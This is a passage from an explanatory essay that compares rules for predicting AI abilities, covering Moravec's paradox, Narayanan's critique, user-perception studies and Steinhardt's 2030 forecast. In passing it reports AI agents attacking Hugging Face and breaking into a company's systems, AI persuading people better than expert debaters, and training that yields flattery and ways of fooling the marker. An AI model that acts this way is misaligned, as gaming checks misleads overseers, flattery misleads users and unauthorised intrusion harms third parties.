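| Abundant data | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fits |
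| Automatic checks | Fits | Fits since 2012 | Fails | Fits since 2024 | Fits since 2024 | Fits |
| Common factor | Fails | Fails | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fails |

Human difficulty and Moravec's paradox give opposite predictions, so each is right where the other is wrong. Moravec's paradox is right about chess, vision and laundry, which were already its standard examples or close to them. Human difficulty, the more naive rule, is right about all three language-model cases. This makes sense because the models learned from people's writing, and it is why Mollick could describe them as "pretty good people" in 2023.

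Arithmetic is the most doubtful entry in those two rows. People find long multiplication hard in their heads but easy enough on paper. If it counts as easy, the two rules swap results in that column. Moravec's evolutionary explanation would still imply that machines should be good at arithmetic.

Predicting AI abilities from abundant data and automatic checks gives the right answer for chess partly by luck. Chess has millions of recorded moves and its games have a clear winner, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching through positions using methods its programmers had written. Abundant data only partly explains AI's progress in olympiad mathematics, because the big improvement came from checked answers rather than new worked solutions.

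The dated entries show the limits of automatic checks. A program could always compare a guess with a person's label for a photograph, or the result of a multiplication with the correct answer, but this helped little until developers had a method that could learn from the comparison. The common factor fails for chess because Deep Blue could only play chess. It partly fits the language models, since newer ones did better at all three tasks, but it does not predict which ability would come first.

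### Narayanan's critique

Narayanan first objects that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. A test would take a fair sample of tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. He argues that researchers look only at the tasks that interest them, which are either easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing football, or hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web.

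People who claim that tasks easy for humans are hard for machines, and the reverse, ignore many tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses or measuring the brightness of an image. They also ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Leaving out both groups makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites, whether or not they are across tasks in general.

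*CogToM* (2026) comes close to the plot that Narayanan asks for, but only for theory of mind. It compares models' average accuracy on each kind of task with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. Most tasks lie near the diagonal, so models tended to do well where the experts agreed, which is the opposite of Moravec's paradox. On a group of exceptions, however, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time and models averaged only 30% to 80%. *CogToM* connects these exceptions with Moravec. Agreement between two experts is only a rough measure of difficulty, but the mixed result is what one would expect from Narayanan's argument.

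He also doubts the evolutionary story. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and a machine may not be able to acquire it without that foundation. Programs like STRIPS reasoned well only in what he calls closed domains, such as chess, where somebody has specified all the rules. They failed in open-ended domains, such as law, because they lacked common sense.

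Narayanan uses vision to show that Moravec's paradox can give false comfort. Vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas before Moravec's book appeared, and they were mainly waiting for fast graphics chips. Narayanan warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly.

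Narayanan himself predicted that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth". The olympiad and FrontierMath results of 2026 make that hard to maintain for closed domains. He had suggested that a lack of automatic checks might be what limits AI reasoning, and mathematics has such checks.

The distinction between closed and open-ended domains has held up better. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, thinks it plausible that for several years AI will be vastly superhuman at formal subjects and still worse than people at most office jobs. The four-axis index offers some support. At the end of August 2026, it placed the best models above every group of human experts on scientific knowledge, but only about level with a skilled generalist on long computer tasks. But the index had scores for just 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten runs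 placed the human groups differently.

Persuasion is a difficult case for Narayanan because it is a very open-ended skill, yet AI has beaten expert persuaders in typed conversation.

Narayanan concludes that people should spend less effort predicting abilities and more adapting to technology that is clearly coming. New abilities take a long time to spread. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo was testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, which gave governments ample time to plan for displaced drivers.

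This is good advice for anything that requires new vehicles or factories, but it is less reassuring about software. ChatGPT came into wide use within months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customers had adopted them. Even a rough warning about abilities is therefore still useful.

### Expecting a human profile

Ordinary users also predict what an AI can do. Someone who has seen a chatbot explain a contract has to decide whether to trust it with a tax return. Inferring one ability from another usually works with people, because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways.

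In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make such inferences. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

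For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model trained on the judgements could often predict which pairs would lead people to change their estimates. It predicted that a wrong answer would do so more often than a right one.

People were often wrong when they inferred one ability of a model from another. After seeing a model correctly answer a question about household saving, they became more confident that it could do a string of small additions, subtractions and multiplications. An economics student who could answer the saving question would rarely fail the arithmetic, but Llama 2, a model from Meta, did.

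Vafa and colleagues then asked which models would suit users who rely on such inferences. If b is the user's confidence that an answer will be right, the model earns

b points if the answer is right, or α × (1 − b) points if it is wrong

so it does best when users are confident about its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. The number α represents the cost of a mistake. It is 1 for someone who uses the model whenever they are more than 50% confident, and 99 for someone who wants to be 99% sure. After scaling so that the maximum was 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% level, 0.569. At the 99% level it had the worst, 0.379, behind even a small early model called Alpaca with 0.392. GPT-4 knew more, but its good answers also made people too sure of the next one.

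The gap at the 99% level is small, and the researchers used their trained model to predict people's beliefs about each system instead of asking them. The Llama 2 example is also dated, because models have become much better at arithmetic, but the general problem remains. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on a set of addition problems but struggled with sudoku and with counting the zeros in a large grid. Misreading the sudoku board may explain some of those errors. Even so, an employer who had seen a new human assistant add perfectly would assume that the assistant could also count.

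*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes related experiments. In one, people accurately predicted a human's performance on one task from performance on another, but predicted poorly for a language model. In another, by Dreyfuss and Raux, people assumed that questions hard for humans would be hard for the model.

People also underestimate machines in a way that fits the logical-robot image. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2019, including field studies with over 56,000 participants, in which consumers gave less weight to an algorithm's advice on tasks they considered subjective. Yet algorithms often did better than people at such tasks.

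An AI that fails at easy tasks but succeeds at harder ones doesn't always put users off. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. For some participants the mistakes were in the simplest diagrams, for others in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the next diagram correctly. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected mistakes on simple diagrams to lower bids more, but the difference, 23 cents against 25, was not statistically significant.

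Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mind unpredictability more than strangeness. A pocket calculator is very unlike a person, since it is superhuman at sums and cannot speak, but people know when to use it. Participants in the study saw ten examples with a visible pattern, followed by a summary. Chatbot users don't get such clear examples or a summary, and the chatbot's fluent conversation encourages them to judge it as a person.

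### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, did fairly well at forecasting without assuming that an AI would have a human profile of abilities. He published *What will GPT-2030 look like?* in June 2023. He thought most people forecast by taking current systems and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable, which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. He preferred to measure past rates of progress, extend them, and look for reasons they might speed up or slow down.

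Steinhardt expected the language models of 2030 to be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking, but to fail at some tasks that people find easy. He reasoned that training on internet data had adapted models to different problems than those evolution had adapted people to. The prediction was bold, since GPT-4 still struggled with school arithmetic at the time, but Steinhardt thought developers could easily fix weaknesses such as arithmetic slips and poor chains of thought.

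| Forecast | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad: median date 2028, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus | Achieved in 2025 |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems by 2030 | On course, with perfect olympiad scores and original proofs |
| Superhuman hacking by 2030 | AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, but that doesn't establish superhuman skill |
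| Several days of human work before needing correction by 2030 | About two working days, at a 50% success rate |
| Possibly very good at manipulating people by 2030 | More persuasive than expert debaters in a June 2026 preprint |
| 40% chance of a general model that can assemble a model Ferrari by 2030 | Open |

A footnote in the Alignment Forum version of *What will GPT-2030 look like?* makes the claim about theorems unusually precise. It proposes giving five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* to the model and to the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego. Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that the model would prove more of them, and faster, than the median professor.

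Other parts of Steinhardt's forecast are harder to score. He estimated that copies of a model could share what they learned and so gain 2,500 human years of experience in a day. Models do train on enormous numbers of attempts, but there is no agreed way to convert those into years of human learning. He also thought models might develop an intuitive grasp of unfamiliar data, such as brain scans or network traffic, but he did not say how anyone would recognise it.

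Where his predictions about mathematics have been wrong so far, they have mostly been too cautious. He also explained in the post why mathematics should move first. He expected the largest effects on tasks that need no slow physical experiments and have either reliable small steps or clear automatic feedback. Wei and Karpathy wrote something similar two years later, when the results were known.

### Rules that fit the past

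The main objection to all these rules is that history provides very few tests of them. AI has changed methods perhaps twice in ways that matter here, first from programs written by hand to networks that learn from examples, and then to training on checked answers. Six cases look like more evidence than they are, because several depend on the same change.

A simple calculation shows how easily a rule can look good. Suppose a worthless rule has an even chance of fitting each case. The probability that it fits at least five out of six is 7/64, or about 11%. With six such rules, if they were independent, the probability that at least one does that well is

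1 − (57/64)^6 ≈ 0.50

If a table compared six useless rules, the best one would look impressive about half the time. The real rules aren't independent, but hindsight adds to the problem, because anyone who scores them already knows the outcomes. Once machines have learned to console people, it is easy to decide that data on consoling was "abundant".

Wei's rule has a weakness similar to the one Narayanan found in Moravec's. Wei supports his rule by observing that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these benchmarks have answers that are easy to check. But he adds that a benchmark with hard-to-check answers would be unlikely to become popular. If researchers rarely measure progress on tasks that are hard to check, they can't tell how far that progress lags.

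One reason to predict an AI's abilities from abundant data and automatic checks is that training uses both, whereas Moravec's paradox relies on a story about the human brain. Another is that Steinhardt made a successful forecast using much the same reasoning. One success doesn't prove the method, however, and another change in how developers build AI could make data or checks matter less, just as learning from examples made written rules matter less.

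### Questions to ask about a new system

A forecaster can do without a universal rule by asking how a particular system works. Four questions cover most of what misled people about language models:

1. What did it learn from? A model trained on the web has seen how people comfort one another, but very few long sums. A household robot may have only a few thousand recordings of hands folding shirts.
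2. What does its training reward? Raters who like warm replies produce warmth and some flattery. Automatic marking produces correct answers, and sometimes ways of fooling the marker.
3. What tools can it use? A model that can run a short program may get a sum right that it would get wrong alone. Access to email or a bank account also changes what its mistakes can cost.
4. How have people tested it? A school examination is a reasonable test for a pupil because pupils who pass can usually do similar work. For a model, the forecaster needs results on tasks close to the intended job, with fresh examples and small changes of wording. GPT-4 solved hardly any Blocksworld puzzles once researchers had disguised the words for the actions and conditions.
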